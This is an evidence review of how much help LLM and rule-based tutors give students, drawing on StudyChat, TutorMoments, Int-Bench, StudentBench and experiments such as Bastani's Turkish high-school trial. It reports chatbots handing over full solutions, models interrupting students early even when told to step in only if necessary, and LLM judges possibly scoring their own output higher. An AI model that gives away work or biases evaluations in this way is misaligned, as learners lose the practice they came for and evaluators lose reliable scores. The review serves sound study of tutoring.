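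Seven larger-scale experiments on physics explanations had similar results. Students learned about equally well from human tutors, dialogue software and step-based text, and better than from a textbook. The exception was students who had not yet taken physics but worked with material written for students who had. They did better with human tutors than with the step-based software, as one would expect, because the text was too hard for them and a person could adapt it.

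VanLehn's slides also suggest that how much students learn from a tutoring conversation depends on the choices the tutor makes. Cordillera, another physics tutor, decided at many points whether to tell the student the next thing or ask her for it. The researchers first had it choose at random and recorded how much students learned, then used those records to train a policy for making these choices. Students taught with the trained policy learned more than those taught with random choices, by 0.84 SD. This gain is far larger than any average difference between step-based and finer-grained tutoring in the review, but it comes from only 29 students with the trained policy and 64 with random choices.

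Later work has also narrowed the plateau claim. *When is tutorial dialogue more effective than step-based tutoring?* (2014) reports benefits from dialogue in "micro-steps". The dialogue took students longer, but the benefits held on five of six learning measures after the researchers adjusted for the extra time.

Human tutors outperform tutoring software by less than people had assumed, perhaps because they mostly do what the software does. In *What Do Human Tutors Do?*, VanLehn reports that they rarely diagnose a student's misconceptions or use sophisticated strategies. They mainly give feedback and hints, and the good ones let the student do as much of the work as possible. Novice tutors sometimes over-scaffold, prompting so much that the student makes fewer errors but also learns less.

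### Which results should carry over to chatbots

The biggest difference between this software and a chatbot is that the software runs the session. A Cognitive Tutor sets the problem, makes the student enter every step and gives her more exercises on skills she hasn't mastered, so a student who copies a bottom-out hint will usually meet the same skill again. In an open chat, she decides what to ask and when to stop, and may never have to produce a step herself. Research on human tutoring doesn't show what happens when students run the session either. VanLehn cites an analysis of 72 one-hour sessions in which students never set the agenda, and school and university students asked only about eight substantial questions an hour.

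The findings on gaming probably carry over to LLM tutors, and may understate the problem, because asking a chatbot for the answer in one sentence takes less effort than clicking through four hints. Neagu and colleagues suggest that students may easily use chats for executive help-seeking by repeatedly rewording their requests. The older defences would also work less well. Removing the last hint from a Cognitive Tutor left a student in class with few other sources of answers, but a student whose LLM tutor refuses can open another chatbot. Most of Baker's students never gamed, though, and not everyone who asks a chatbot for a solution is necessarily gaming. Shih's results suggest looking at what the student does with the solution.

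Worked examples should carry over best to LLM tutors, because students benefit from reading a correct solution, whoever wrote it. LearnLab recommends alternating examples with problems and hiding each example while the student solves the next problem, to prevent copying, though it acknowledges that the evidence for hiding examples is mostly theoretical. An LLM tutor could follow this advice by solving 5(x − 2) = 30 in full and then sending the student back to her own equation.

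Expertise reversal depends on the student, so it should apply to any kind of tutor. The difficulty is judging how much a given student knows. Rule-based tutors have a record of a student's first tries on every skill. A chatbot opened for one homework question has only what she types, which may be very little. VanLehn reports that human tutors can often tell within a few minutes how much support a student needs, so the problem is solvable.

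The result on automatic hints is the least likely to apply to AI tutors. It comes from one lesson, where the rule for giving hints ignored the kind of error, and requested and automatic help are hard to tell apart in a chat. For example, a student who writes "I got x = 19/3" has not asked for a hint, but most chatbots would give her one.

The plateau is a reason not to expect better learning merely because a tutor can hold a conversation. But LLMs understand students' own words much better than the dialogue systems in VanLehn's review did, so they might be better at choosing when to ask and when to tell, which was the source of Cordillera's gain. The jump from 0.31 to 0.76 SD came from feedback on each step, which developers had written and checked in advance. An LLM generates its feedback on the spot, so it can make mistakes that the older tutors mostly avoided. If it accepts an incorrect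 step such as 3x + 2 = 21, the student loses the main benefit of step-based tutoring.

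## How much help do LLM tutors give, and how soon?

Rule-based tutors gave hints in an order set by their designers, with the answer last. A chatbot has no such order and can give a full solution in its first reply. How often that happens depends on the model, the developer's instructions and what the student types. Researchers can measure this by rating the replies, without testing students.

### What students got from an ordinary chatbot

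Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Pedagogical Behavior in AI Tutoring Interactions*, rated 14,637 chatbot replies to 203 students in an introductory AI course at the University of Massachusetts Amherst. The replies come from StudyChat, a public dataset of conversations from two semesters in 2024 and 2025. Students could use the chatbot for seven programming assignments but not in the three exams. The chatbot ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, and its only instruction was "You are a helpful assistant."

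The researchers sorted the replies into five levels, according to how much of the task each reply did for the student.

| Level | What the reply does | Example | Share of replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, Solving | Gives a complete solution to the student's own task, ready to use | A full Python function using the student's variables | 55.2% |
| 3, Explaining | Explains an approach that the student still has to apply | An account of how a standard testing method works and why it might suit the task | 40.3% |
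| 2, Hinting | Points to a relevant idea or to where the error is | Naming the part of the program that probably contains the mistake | 0.3% |
| 1, Prompting | Asks the student to reason or try first | Asking what would happen if a setting were too high | 2.0% |
| 0, Minimal | Gives no real help with the task | Declining to complete the assignment | 2.2% |

More than 95% of the replies either solved the student's task or explained how to do it, and only 43 were hints. The average level of help was 3.43. Replies to requests to write something, such as code, gave the most help (3.72 on average), but even replies to questions about the assignment or existing code averaged 3.27.

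GPT-4o-mini also did the rating, so Lee and colleagues checked its ratings. Two of them rated 300 replies by hand and agreed with each other on 95%. The model's ratings matched theirs on about three quarters. Most of the mismatches were full solutions that the model had rated as explanations (57 replies, compared with 9 explanations rated as full solutions), so the true share of full solutions is probably above 55%. The figure for prompting is less reliable, because the model rated only three of the 300 replies as prompting and the researchers disagreed with all three ratings.

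A high level of help isn't necessarily too much help. A student who asks what a search algorithm is and gets an explanation may not have missed anything worth working out alone. The scale also has no obvious place for a hint that gives away nearly all of the answer but still ends with a question.

After a full solution, 30% of students' next messages asked the chatbot to write something else, compared with 19% after an explanation. Most of that gap reflects what the students already wanted. Among students who had just asked the chatbot to write something, 48% asked again after a solution and 47% after an explanation.

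Lee and colleagues also tested whether the amount of help predicted exam scores. They first predicted each student's score from earlier marks and how many messages of each type the student had sent. These factors explained 12%, 30% and 24% of the variation in scores on the three exams. Adding the average level of help explained another 1 to 2 percentage points, which could be chance (p = 0.07 to 0.15). Students who had received more help did slightly better on the first two exams and slightly worse on the third.

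This is only weak evidence that the amount of help doesn't matter. Nearly all replies came from the top two levels, so students differed little in how much help they got, and the data can't show how they would have done with a tutor that mostly gave hints. The analysis also controlled for the kinds of messages students sent. Students who asked for code got the most help, so this control may have hidden part of any effect.

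### Whether the help fitted the moment

To identify over-scaffolding, researchers need to know how much help the student needed. Zhang and colleagues point out that most tests of LLM tutors don't account for this. One widely used benchmark, MathTutorBench, scores replies that scaffold higher than replies that give the answer, and another, MRBench, penalises revealing the answer. Both do so regardless of the student's state. *The learner who does not learn* (2026) similarly criticises most evaluations for scoring separate teaching moves without regard to what the learner knows or what stage of learning they have reached.

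For their benchmark, TutorMoments, Zhang and colleagues asked 27 American teachers to read transcripts of online one-to-one sessions, nearly all in maths, in which trained volunteers and college students tutored children in grades 2 to 7. The teachers marked 1,536 points at which a tutor chose, or should have chosen, between making the work easier and making it more demanding. For each point, between three and four teachers on average wrote down what the situation called for, what the tutor did and how well it worked.

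In one case, a child starting a new problem said they didn't need help, but the tutor still walked them through every step with guiding questions. A teacher called this over-scaffolding. It took away the child's chance to make sense of the problem and kept the tutor from seeing what the child understood.

The teachers' majority view determined the label for each moment. They judged 738 moments right for scaffolding and 260 right for pushing for rigor. The test uses all 260 rigor moments and a random 260 of the scaffolding moments, 520 in total.

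To test an LLM, the researchers cut the transcript just before the tutor's choice and have the LLM take over as tutor. It writes three messages. Between them, Claude Opus 4.6 writes two replies in the manner of the real child, with the whole original transcript to copy from. (Even so, these simulated children learned unnaturally well in pilot runs, so the scores cover only what the tutor does.)

*TutorMoments* (2026), a summary from Ai2, the research institute that released the benchmark, describes a child who reads 4/4 as "four fourths" but can't say what it means. The human tutor stated the rule that a number over itself equals 1. The LLM asked the child to picture a pizza cut into four pieces with all four still there, then asked about 5/5, and then asked the child to solve 2/5 + 3/5. The scoring system classed the LLM's response as scaffolding.

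For each replay, a language model writes a short description of what the tutor did, in the style of the teachers' notes. Further prompts break this description into single actions and produce yes-or-no answers on whether the tutor scaffolded, pushed for rigor or over-scaffolded. These answers give three scores:

- Appropriate scaffolding: S = (scaffolding moments in which the tutor scaffolded and did not over-scaffold) / 260
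- Appropriate rigor: R = (rigor moments in which the tutor pushed for rigor and did not over-scaffold) / 260
- Avoiding over-scaffolding: O = (moments of either kind in which the tutor did not over-scaffold) / 520

A tutor can both scaffold and push for rigor in the same replay without losing the point, but it always loses the point if it over-scaffolds. The average of S and R therefore can't be higher than O. A tutor that gives too much help in most moments will score badly on everything, even if it also asks good questions.

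Zhang and colleagues ran seven models with two prompts. The plain prompt told the model to use what it knew about great tutoring. The "evaluation-aware" prompt described the choice between support and rigor and warned against over-scaffolding. The table gives the scores as percentages.

| Tutor | S, plain | R, plain | O, plain | S, aware | R, aware | O, aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 61.5 | 20.8 | 46.2 | 85.8 | 83.1 | 89.6 |
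| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 57.3 | 8.5 | 43.7 | 83.1 | 79.2 | 91.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72.7 | 22.3 | 54.6 | 89.6 | 71.2 | 85.4 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 72.3 | 15.8 | 59.8 | 88.5 | 64.6 | 81.7 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 48.5 | 8.8 | 37.9 | 71.2 | 49.2 | 62.3 |
| GPT 5.5 | 26.9 | 4.6 | 17.3 | 77.3 | 53.1 | 66.5 |
| GPT 5.4 mini | 18.1 | 2.3 | 18.8 | 73.8 | 40.4 | 59.8 |

The human tutors, who of course had neither prompt, scored 45.8 for scaffolding, 18.2 for rigor and 49.6 for avoiding over-scaffolding.

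With the plain prompt, GPT 5.5 avoided over-scaffolding in 90 of the 520 moments (17%) and pushed appropriately for rigor in 12 of the 260 that called for it (5%). No model did so in as many as a quarter of those 260 moments. With the evaluation-aware prompt, GPT 5.5 avoided over-scaffolding in 67% of moments, and every other score in the table rose too.

However, the evaluation-aware prompt calls over-scaffolding the "single most common tutoring failure" and describes it in much the same terms as the scorer's instructions. The gains therefore show that models can follow a description of good tutoring. The plain-prompt scores are a better guide to what a student gets after typing "can you tutor me?" into a general chatbot, unless the company that runs it adds teaching instructions.

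The prompts also changed which moves the models used. With the plain prompt, leading questions made up 16–23% of the models' actions, compared with 10% of the human tutors' actions. With the other prompt, most models asked students to justify their answers about three to five times as often as the human tutors did, but this was nearly the only way the models pushed for rigor. Ai2 notes that the human tutors used a wider range of strategies and were much more likely to let the student work alone.

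A model could therefore score well by asking "why?" in every situation. To check for this, Zhang and colleagues measured how much each tutor's mix of moves differed between rigor moments and scaffolding moments. They used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two mixes are identical:

D(rigor ‖ scaffolding) = Σ r × log(r / s)

Here r is the share of a tutor's actions in rigor moments that are one type of move, s is that type's share in scaffolding moments, and the sum runs over all types. The human tutors scored 0.18. With the plain prompt, GPT 5.5 scored 0.05, so it did almost the same thing whatever the child needed. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rose from 0.13 to 0.35 with the evaluation-aware prompt. Claude Opus 4.8 stayed at 0.18, although its rigor score quadrupled. It may have become more demanding everywhere without getting better at telling the two kinds of moment apart.

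### Can a model judge over-scaffolding?

These scores depend on a language model's ability to recognise over-scaffolding. Zhang and colleagues tested this by comparing the scorer's verdicts with the teachers' notes on transcripts they had not used to develop the scorer. With Claude Opus 4.8 as the scorer, at least one teacher had noted over-scaffolding in 72% of the moments it flagged, but two or more had done so in only 36%. It found 68% of the cases that any teacher had noted, and 82% of those that two or more had noted. So it catches most of the obvious cases but also flags many that most teachers didn't mention.

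The scorer found 90% of the cases of scaffolding that teachers had noted, but only 55% of the cases of rigor. The low rigor scores in the table are therefore probably somewhat too low, although a model that asks "how did you get that?" may be easier to score than a human tutor who quietly waits.

The scores also depend on which model does the scoring. GPT-5.5 found only 46% of the over-scaffolding that any teacher had noted, and Gemini 2.5 Pro found 36%, so either would probably have given every tutor a better score for avoiding over-scaffolding. Zhang and colleagues wrote their scoring prompts mainly for Claude and warn that models may score their own output higher. This bias may have helped the Claude tutors take the top two places for rigor under the evaluation-aware prompt. It can't explain the whole ranking, because the Gemini tutors beat the Claude tutors on several other scores.

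Mussabayev, Zavertyaev and colleagues (2026) had similar trouble in *SIT-Eval*. They used a simulated student that did things tutors find difficult, such as getting distracted or asking for the answer, and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 judge the tutor's replies against twelve rules. On test dialogues where the correct verdict was known, the judge was right 84% of the time, but only 77% on the rule against revealing information. Guessing would have been right about half the time. All eight models they tested, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 itself, did worst at clarifying unclear messages and at Socratic questioning.

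### How early do models step in?

In all of these tests the tutor had to reply, but a human tutor sitting beside a student often watches in silence. Teo and colleagues allowed for this in Int-Bench, their experiment with a simulated student, played by the small language model Qwen2.5-7B. The teacher had the correct solution and read the student's reasoning 50 characters at a time, but could step in only once. The benchmark has 1,500 problems, split evenly among maths, debugging code and brain teasers.

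Teo and colleagues define two measures:

- Intervention frequency = (problems on which the teacher stepped in) / (all problems)
- Relative timing = (characters of reasoning shown before the teacher stepped in) / (characters in the student's full reasoning)

If a student's reasoning would run to 1,000 characters and the teacher steps in after 250, the relative timing is 0.25. The four models that played the teacher stepped in on 90% of problems, with an average relative timing of 0.18, but the models differed a great deal. The table shows the results for maths, where the student solved 70% of the problems without help.

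| Teacher | Stepped in | Stepped in when the student would have been right anyway | Relative timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 100% | 100% | 0.07 |
| GPT-5.2 | 97% | 95% | 0.15 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 81% | 74% | 0.33 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 37% | 13% | 0.46 |

GPT-OSS-120B stepped in on every problem, after an average of 67 characters, or about a dozen words. Gemini 3 Flash mostly left a successful student alone. It stepped in more often on brain teasers, 86% of the time, but the student got only 14% of those right without help.

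Teo and colleagues also gave the models the student's complete reasoning and told them whether the final answer was correct. The models then stepped in on only 54% of problems, and on fewer than 3% of those the student had solved. So they could leave a student alone when told that the student's answer was correct, but in the ordinary condition most of them stepped in before it was clear whether the student would succeed.

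On the 30 brain teasers that people also worked on, the models stepped in 94% of the time, about a quarter of the way through the student's reasoning (a relative timing of 0.24). People stepped in 74% of the time, about three quarters of the way through (0.74).

The comparison between models and people isn't exact, because the models had to answer yes or no after every 50 characters, while people pressed one key to keep reading and another to interrupt. Being asked so often could by itself produce many interruptions. A teacher with a 10% chance of saying yes each time would interrupt on 88% of problems if asked 20 times. But this can't explain why some models interrupted so early. On the debugging problems, GPT-5.2 interrupted at the first opportunity whether it saw 50 characters at a time, 300 characters or a whole sentence. It also did so when the researchers told it to intervene only if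 truly necessary.

### How much the messages gave away

In one brain teaser, the word BEETROOT changes letter by letter into YOURSELF, and the answer is "be true to yourself". GPT-5.2 stepped in after 50 characters, when the student had barely begun to describe the puzzle. It explained that BEETROOT sounds like "be true to" and that YOURSELF stays as it is. A person playing the teacher let the student work through a long, mistaken explanation and then suggested saying the phrase out loud.

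Teo and colleagues sorted all the messages on the 30 brain teasers by how much of the solution they revealed. These figures are for teachers who watched the reasoning unfold.

| What the message gave away | People | LLMs |
|---|---|---|
| The full solution | 5.4% | 14.2% |
| The answer, without a full explanation | 5.4% | 5.3% |
| Nearly the whole solution, or so few options that little was left to do | 29.7% | 45.1% |
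| The key idea | 27.0% | 31.0% |
| Anything else, such as a small correction, a general hint or praise | 32.4% | 4.5% |

The third row is roughly what this report calls a near-answer hint, and it was the most common kind of message from both people and models. The clearest difference is in the last row, where about a third of people's messages gave away less than the key idea, while the models' messages hardly ever did. The other gaps are less certain because there were only 111 human messages, so 5.4% is six of them, and because GPT-5.2, one of the four teachers, sorted the messages into categories.

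The models' help improved the student's answers. Across all 1,500 problems, about 26% of interventions turned a wrong answer into a right one, and 5% turned a right answer into a wrong one. However, the student often didn't need further reasoning to benefit. In debugging, accuracy rose by a net 24 percentage points when the student had to answer immediately after the message, but by only 17 when it could keep reasoning. Teo and colleagues suggest that the messages may have contained the solution, so the student only had to copy it.

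The gains didn't carry over to related problems. On those, a record of the helped attempt changed accuracy by at most 4 points up or down, and a record of the student's own unhelped attempt changed it by at most 3, so the teachers' messages added almost nothing. Teo and colleagues think the messages may have been too specific to one problem to be useful on another.

### Are newer models more restrained?

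Developers have released newer models since these studies. StudyChat used a small model from 2024. Int-Bench tested GPT-5.2 and other models from the same period, and *SIT-Eval*, which came out in October 2026, tested models no newer than those. TutorMoments, which Ai2 published in August 2026, tested the newest models of the group.

The results don't suggest that stronger models help less by default. With the plain prompt, GPT 5.5 avoided over-scaffolding in 17% of moments, and the much smaller GPT 5.4 mini did so in 19%. Gemini 3.5 Flash avoided it slightly more often than the older Gemini 2.5 Pro but pushed for rigor less. The developer seems to matter more than how new or capable the model is. In TutorMoments, the two OpenAI models gave too much help far more often than the Claude and Gemini models, and in Int-Bench the two OpenAI models stepped in earliest.

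The *StudentBench* trial of AI tutors for the GRE gives some support for this. The researchers recorded whether tutors showed each of six teaching behaviours at least once in a session, drawing on research about practices such as asking students for explanations and leaving them room for an attempt. Tutors from the same developer had similar scores, and no developer's range overlapped with another's. The researchers think this may reflect how each company trains its models.

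### How much better are human tutors?

By the TutorMoments scores, human tutors also gave too much help, in half of the moments. Both Gemini models did so less often, even with the plain prompt. The human tutors' rigor score was 18%, below those of Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

But the comparison is unfair to the human tutors, as Ai2 says. The teachers looked for moments where the tutoring could have gone better, so the benchmark overrepresents the tutors' mistakes. The tutors were also volunteers and college students, and an experienced maths teacher might do much better.

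Int-Bench is no better as a test of expert teaching, because its human teachers were paid online participants and about half had never taught. They stepped in on 37% of the brain teasers that the student would have solved alone, compared with 72% for the models. Once people knew how the student's attempt ended, they still commented on 40% of the brain teasers the student had solved, while the models commented on none. Some of these comments only praised or confirmed the answer, and others pointed out a faulty step on the way to a correct answer. A measure that counts every message as an intervention can't distinguish praise from doing the student's work.

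Experienced teachers don't fully agree about the right amount of help either. When more than one teacher had commented on whether a TutorMoments moment called for scaffolding, they were unanimous in 68% of cases, compared with 63% for rigor. If two out of three teachers said that a moment called for rigor, a tutor that agreed with the third would lose the point. Some of the disagreement may be noise, because the teachers may have been judging slightly different points in the conversation.

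This makes small differences between models hard to interpret, but it matters less for large ones. A model that over-scaffolds in 83% of moments, when volunteers do so in 50% by the same measure, is probably giving too much help by any reasonable standard.

### Do better scores mean more learning?

None of these studies shows that a tutor with a better score teaches more. Zhang and colleagues say they have not yet tested whether tutors that do well on TutorMoments improve real students' learning. Lee and colleagues had exam results, but their students received amounts of help too similar for a useful comparison. Adak and colleagues say more generally that keeping to a limit on help is not evidence that the learner benefits.

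*StudentBench* is the only study here that compares scores for teaching behaviour with what real students learned. Some AI tutors that ranked low on lesson planning, practice problems or conversation still produced gains on an unaided test as large as those from human tutors. This is a reason not to treat a behaviour score as a measure of learning. But the result offers little evidence about over-scaffolding, because the conversation score only recorded whether a good behaviour appeared at least once. A tutor could ask for one explanation, give away every answer after that, and still get credit for asking.

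The students were also mostly aged 18 to 23, and they were paid to spend an hour preparing for a test on material they had largely seen before. As worked examples show, a full explanation can teach a lot when a student is motivated to study it. The results might be different for a thirteen-year-old who just wants to finish her homework.

*StudentBench* suggests that speed may have helped the low-ranked tutors. Average reply times ranged from 1.9 seconds for GPT-5.4 mini to 31 seconds for GPT-5.5 Pro. In the maths sessions, students with faster tutors sent more messages, students who sent more messages got more practice problems right, and those who got more right gained more on the test. The study found no significant link of this kind in the verbal sessions. It also did not assign reply times at random, so speed may not have caused the larger gains in maths.

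If speed matters, tutors that choose their help carefully could be at a disadvantage. In TutorMoments, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were two of the three best models for scaffolding and rigor with the evaluation-aware prompt, but each averaged more than ten seconds per reply. Zhang and colleagues say this may be too slow for a real product. A student who has to wait that long for a good question might give up and ask a faster chatbot for the answer.

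## Do students learn less when the tutor gives answers or strong hints?

The best evidence on whether heavy help reduces learning comes from experiments that give it to some students and not others. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024; published in PNAS in 2025) reports a well-known one from autumn 2023. Nearly a thousand students at a large high school in Turkey practised mathematics with a plain chatbot, a chatbot that held back answers, or no chatbot.

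### Two chatbots and a textbook

About fifty classes in grades 9 to 11 took part, each in four 90-minute sessions that covered about 15% of the term's maths curriculum. In each session the teacher reviewed a topic and solved an example on the board. Students then worked through practice problems and took an exam with books and laptops closed. Teachers had written every exam problem to resemble one of the practice problems, so the exam mostly measured near transfer. Practice and exam both counted towards students' grades, and graders from outside the school marked the work blind.

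Students in the control classes practised with their textbook and notes. The others also got a laptop running one of two chatbots built on GPT-4. A working-paper version, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, includes the instructions for both chatbots.

The plain chatbot, GPT Base, had short instructions that told GPT-4 to tutor the student through the problem and to follow the student's instructions carefully. They included the problem but not its solution. Students who asked GPT Base for an answer usually got one.

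GPT Tutor had much longer instructions. It was to ask students for their work so far before helping, start with as little information as possible, give more if they still struggled, and never provide the full solution. For each problem, teachers also supplied at least one correct solution, a list of common mistakes and advice on how to respond to them. In one problem, students had to find the line through (−2, 3) parallel to 2x − 3y + 5 = 0. If a student had made no progress, GPT Tutor was to ask what they knew about the slopes of parallel lines. If the student thought the slope was 2, it was to warn them that the equation wasn't in a form that shows the slope directly.

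GPT Tutor could still give strong hints, because its instructions allowed a hint to include the next step. They also required it to tell students whether their answer was right. A persistent student could therefore complete a four-step problem using hints that nearly gave the answer, without seeing a full solution.

### Double the practice score, the same exam score

The table shows the control group's average scores and, for the chatbot groups, those averages plus the estimated effect of each chatbot.

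| Group | Practice | Change from control | Unaided exam | Change from control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook and notes | 28% | | 32% | |
| GPT Base | 42% | +48% | 27% | −17% |
| GPT Tutor | 65% | +127% | 32% | −1% |

These percentages are relative to the control group's score, which makes the changes look large. The 17% fall on the exam is 5.4 points out of 100, or about 0.19 SD. The estimate also varies with the analysis, from a fall of 3.5 points in the preregistered simple comparison of averages to between 4.1 and 6.9 points in other analyses. All were statistically significant.

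The GPT Tutor result is more informative about strong hints. Students using GPT Tutor scored 65% in practice and 32% on very similar problems shortly afterwards. The confidence interval for the tutor's effect on exam scores was about −3 to +2 points, so the experiment was large enough to detect even a modest benefit. If a tenth of the 36-point advantage in practice had carried over, exam scores would have risen by 3.6 points, which is outside that interval.

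The hints more than doubled practice scores, but students who got them did not do measurably better than students with a textbook on the exam that day. A likely reason is that the tutor supplied ideas that students then had to find for themselves in the exam. Students may also have learned something from the hints but lost about as much by making fewer attempts of their own. The exam scores aren't enough to tell which explanation is right. No one tested the students later, when either group might have done better.

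Both chatbots also narrowed the gap between stronger and weaker students during practice, but on the exam the gap was as wide as in the control group. Practice marks alone would have made the weaker students appear to be catching up.

### Why the plain chatbot did harm

GPT-4 often got these problems wrong, so it may have taught students mistakes. Bastani and colleagues asked GPT Base "What is the answer?" ten times for each of the 57 practice problems. It was right 51% of the time, used a wrong method 42% of the time, and made an arithmetic error the rest of the time.

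These errors greatly lowered students' practice scores. But students did not do clearly worse on an exam problem when GPT Base had often used a wrong method on the matching practice problem. Its arithmetic errors had a negative but uncertain effect on exam scores (p < 0.10), and they were too rare to explain much of the drop in exam scores.

Students also seem to have copied the tutor's answers without checking the working. A high school student who follows a solution should catch an arithmetic slip more easily than a flawed method, but both kinds of error lowered scores by about the same amount.

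In the first session, 29% of students' opening messages to GPT Base asked for the answer and another 38% just pasted in the question. By the fourth session, 36% asked for the answer. Students using GPT Tutor soon mostly stopped asking for the answer, and by the fourth session their most common opening message was an attempted answer, such as "the answer is 456". They also sent more messages and spent 13% more time with the chatbot than students using GPT Base.

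Bastani and colleagues count these attempted answers as real engagement, and many probably were. But GPT Tutor told students whether an answer was right, so some students may have been guessing and checking, which is how students gamed the older tutoring software. This could help explain why practice scores rose so much while exam scores did not change.

Students elsewhere may also use chatbots to get through homework faster. In *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, Cosyn and Kurd-Misto (2026) analysed 3.2 million learning records from ALEKS, an online maths program. Over the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release, time spent on word problems, which are easy to paste into a chatbot, fell by 27% in college, 31% in high school and 9% in middle school, with no detectable change in grade 5. This wasn't an experiment, and both authors work for McGraw Hill, which sells ALEKS, but the records cover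 far more students than a trial usually would.

### What the students thought they had learned

After each exam, students estimated how much they had learned and how well they had done. Those with GPT Base did not think they had learned less or done worse than the control group, although they had done worse. Those with GPT Tutor thought they had done significantly better, although they hadn't.

The researchers also asked how many minutes of exam time students would give up to have the chatbot's help. GPT Base students would give up about two minutes more than the control group, and GPT Tutor students nearly four minutes more. This is sensible for someone who wants a better mark, since both chatbots raised marks while students had them. It becomes a problem when students use the same judgement to decide how to study.

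### Would a stronger model do less harm?

GPT-4 got half of the problems wrong, and current models would get nearly all of them right. The Turkish data give a rough idea of how much this would matter. On problems that GPT Base always got right, it raised practice scores by an estimated 36 points, about the same as GPT Tutor's gain. This suggests that GPT Tutor's big lead over GPT Base in practice came mainly from having the teachers' solutions, and much less from how it tutored.

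A more accurate GPT Base would therefore have raised practice scores. It is unclear whether it would still have lowered exam scores, because the estimate for error-free problems is −3.5 points with a standard error of 2.7.

The three experiments in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* come closer to an answer. All three used GPT-5. In the two on fractions, the assistant had the solution to every problem, so participants could type "answer?" and get a correct one. American adults recruited online solved a series of problems with or without the assistant. The researchers then removed it without warning and gave everyone three more problems to solve alone. Participants could skip any problem, their pay didn't depend on their answers, and they saw the correct solution after each mistake.

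| Task | People analysed | Solved alone: AI group | Solved alone: control | Effect (SD) | Skipped: AI group | Skipped: control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 57% | 74% | −0.45 | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, with a pretest | 585 | 71% | 77% | −0.20 | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% | 89% | −0.42 | 8% | 1% |

The result in the top row is too large because Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the twelve practice problems, and weak participants in the AI group could solve three by copying from the assistant. This rule and an attention check removed 43 of the 163 people in the control group but only 6 of the 191 in the AI group, so the control group lost most of its weakest members. The repeat experiment instead excluded people based on a pretest taken without AI. The effect shrank by more than half, to about the size of GPT Base's effect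 in Turkey, and the difference in skipping was no longer significant (p = 0.24).

The harm therefore doesn't seem to depend on wrong answers, but it may not all be a loss of skill. In each of the three experiments, skipped problems accounted for about half the gap between the groups, and people are unlikely to forget how to subtract fractions in fifteen minutes. Liu and colleagues suggest that instant answers change people's sense of how long a task should take, so working alone feels harder than before. They also think that people who never work unaided don't find out what they are capable of.

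A more mundane explanation is that people get annoyed when a useful tool vanishes and stop trying for a few minutes. The researchers tried to control for this by giving the control group a sidebar that also disappeared. But in the fractions experiment the sidebar showed only pretest solutions that people had already seen, and in the reading experiment it showed only general test-taking tips, so losing it would hardly have bothered anyone. Everyone took the test immediately, and Liu and colleagues say they don't know whether the effect would last for hours or days.

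Two university studies of mathematical proof also found that AI help improved students' assisted work without significantly improving their exam scores. In *Generative AI alone may not be enough*, Chen, Judicke and colleagues (2025) gave some of 148 students an LLM tutor that reviewed their proofs. Their homework scores rose, but the tutor had no significant effect on exams. *Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning* (2026) describes the same pattern for students who got access to AI support earlier than their classmates. It also cites a programming experiment by Bassner and others in which AI raised practice scores but did not significantly improve knowledge or understanding of code. None of these studies found the harm that GPT Base caused.

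### Reading with a chatbot or with a notepad

*Effects of LLM use and note-taking on reading comprehension and memory* (Kreijkes, Kewenig and colleagues, 2026) tested whether pupils in England remember more of a text after discussing it with a chatbot or after taking notes. The researchers recruited 405 pupils aged 14 and 15 from seven secondary schools and analysed the results of 344. Each pupil studied two history passages, one on apartheid and one on the Cuban missile crisis, for 10 to 15 minutes each. For one passage, all the pupils used only a chatbot. For the other, some only took notes, and the rest took notes and used a chatbot. They took a surprise test three days later.

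After taking notes, pupils averaged 10.8 out of 20 on recalling facts, compared with 8.8 after using the chatbot alone. On questions that required connecting ideas, they averaged 4.9 out of 12, compared with 4.0. Pupils who used both the chatbot and notes did only slightly better than with the chatbot alone (9.7 against 9.0 for facts, and 4.1 against 3.8 for connecting ideas). An indirect comparison suggests that adding the chatbot made note-taking less effective.

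More pupils preferred the chatbot (42%) than preferred notes (27%), and they thought the chatbot had helped them more. Among pupils who preferred using the chatbot alone to using it with notes, the most common reason was that it did the work for them.

The three-day delay makes this stronger evidence about memory than the same-day tests in the other experiments. But the pupils used GPT-3.5 Turbo, which was already an old model in 2024, and no group only read the passage. The chatbot may have taught them more than reading alone would have, though less than taking notes. Note-taking is also a tough comparison for a chatbot that pupils could use however they liked, because it is demanding and decades of evidence supports it.

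### When access to AI helped

Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, found the opposite with 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College in the United States. Students had up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay on the topic. Half of the lab groups could use AI, with a ChatGPT account already open on their computers, and the rest could use anything on the web except AI.

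The AI groups scored 7.2 percentage points higher on an unaided test immediately afterwards (0.28 SD) and 3.9 points higher a week later (0.21 SD). They also wrote better essays without AI a week later (0.24 SD). Students in both conditions spent about the same time learning, so the result can't be due to extra study.

How students used the AI probably explains much of the difference between the Middlebury and Turkish results. In Turkey, students were practicing by solving problems, and asking for the answer replaced that practice. At Middlebury, students mostly asked ChatGPT to explain concepts, and with AI they spent less of their time writing and more of it reading and searching. Students who had the AI do the writing submitted better essays that day, but their advantage was gone a week later. That comparison is weak, though, because these students were only 9% of the AI users and had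 chosen to work that way.

*ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* (2024) is another counterexample, in mathematics. In an experiment with 274 participants, those who got help written by ChatGPT gained 17%, compared with 1.85% for those who got no help. The help relied on worked solutions, so this result agrees with the older finding that beginners learn well from them. It is hard to reconcile with the idea that giving away a solution is harmful in itself. The harm may instead come when students copy the answer to finish an exercise rather than read the solution to learn the method.

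### Experiments that changed the amount of help

Most of these experiments compared using a chatbot with using a textbook, a notepad or the student's own effort. To test directly whether a tutor gives too much help, researchers can give two groups the same tutor and have it reveal more to one of them.

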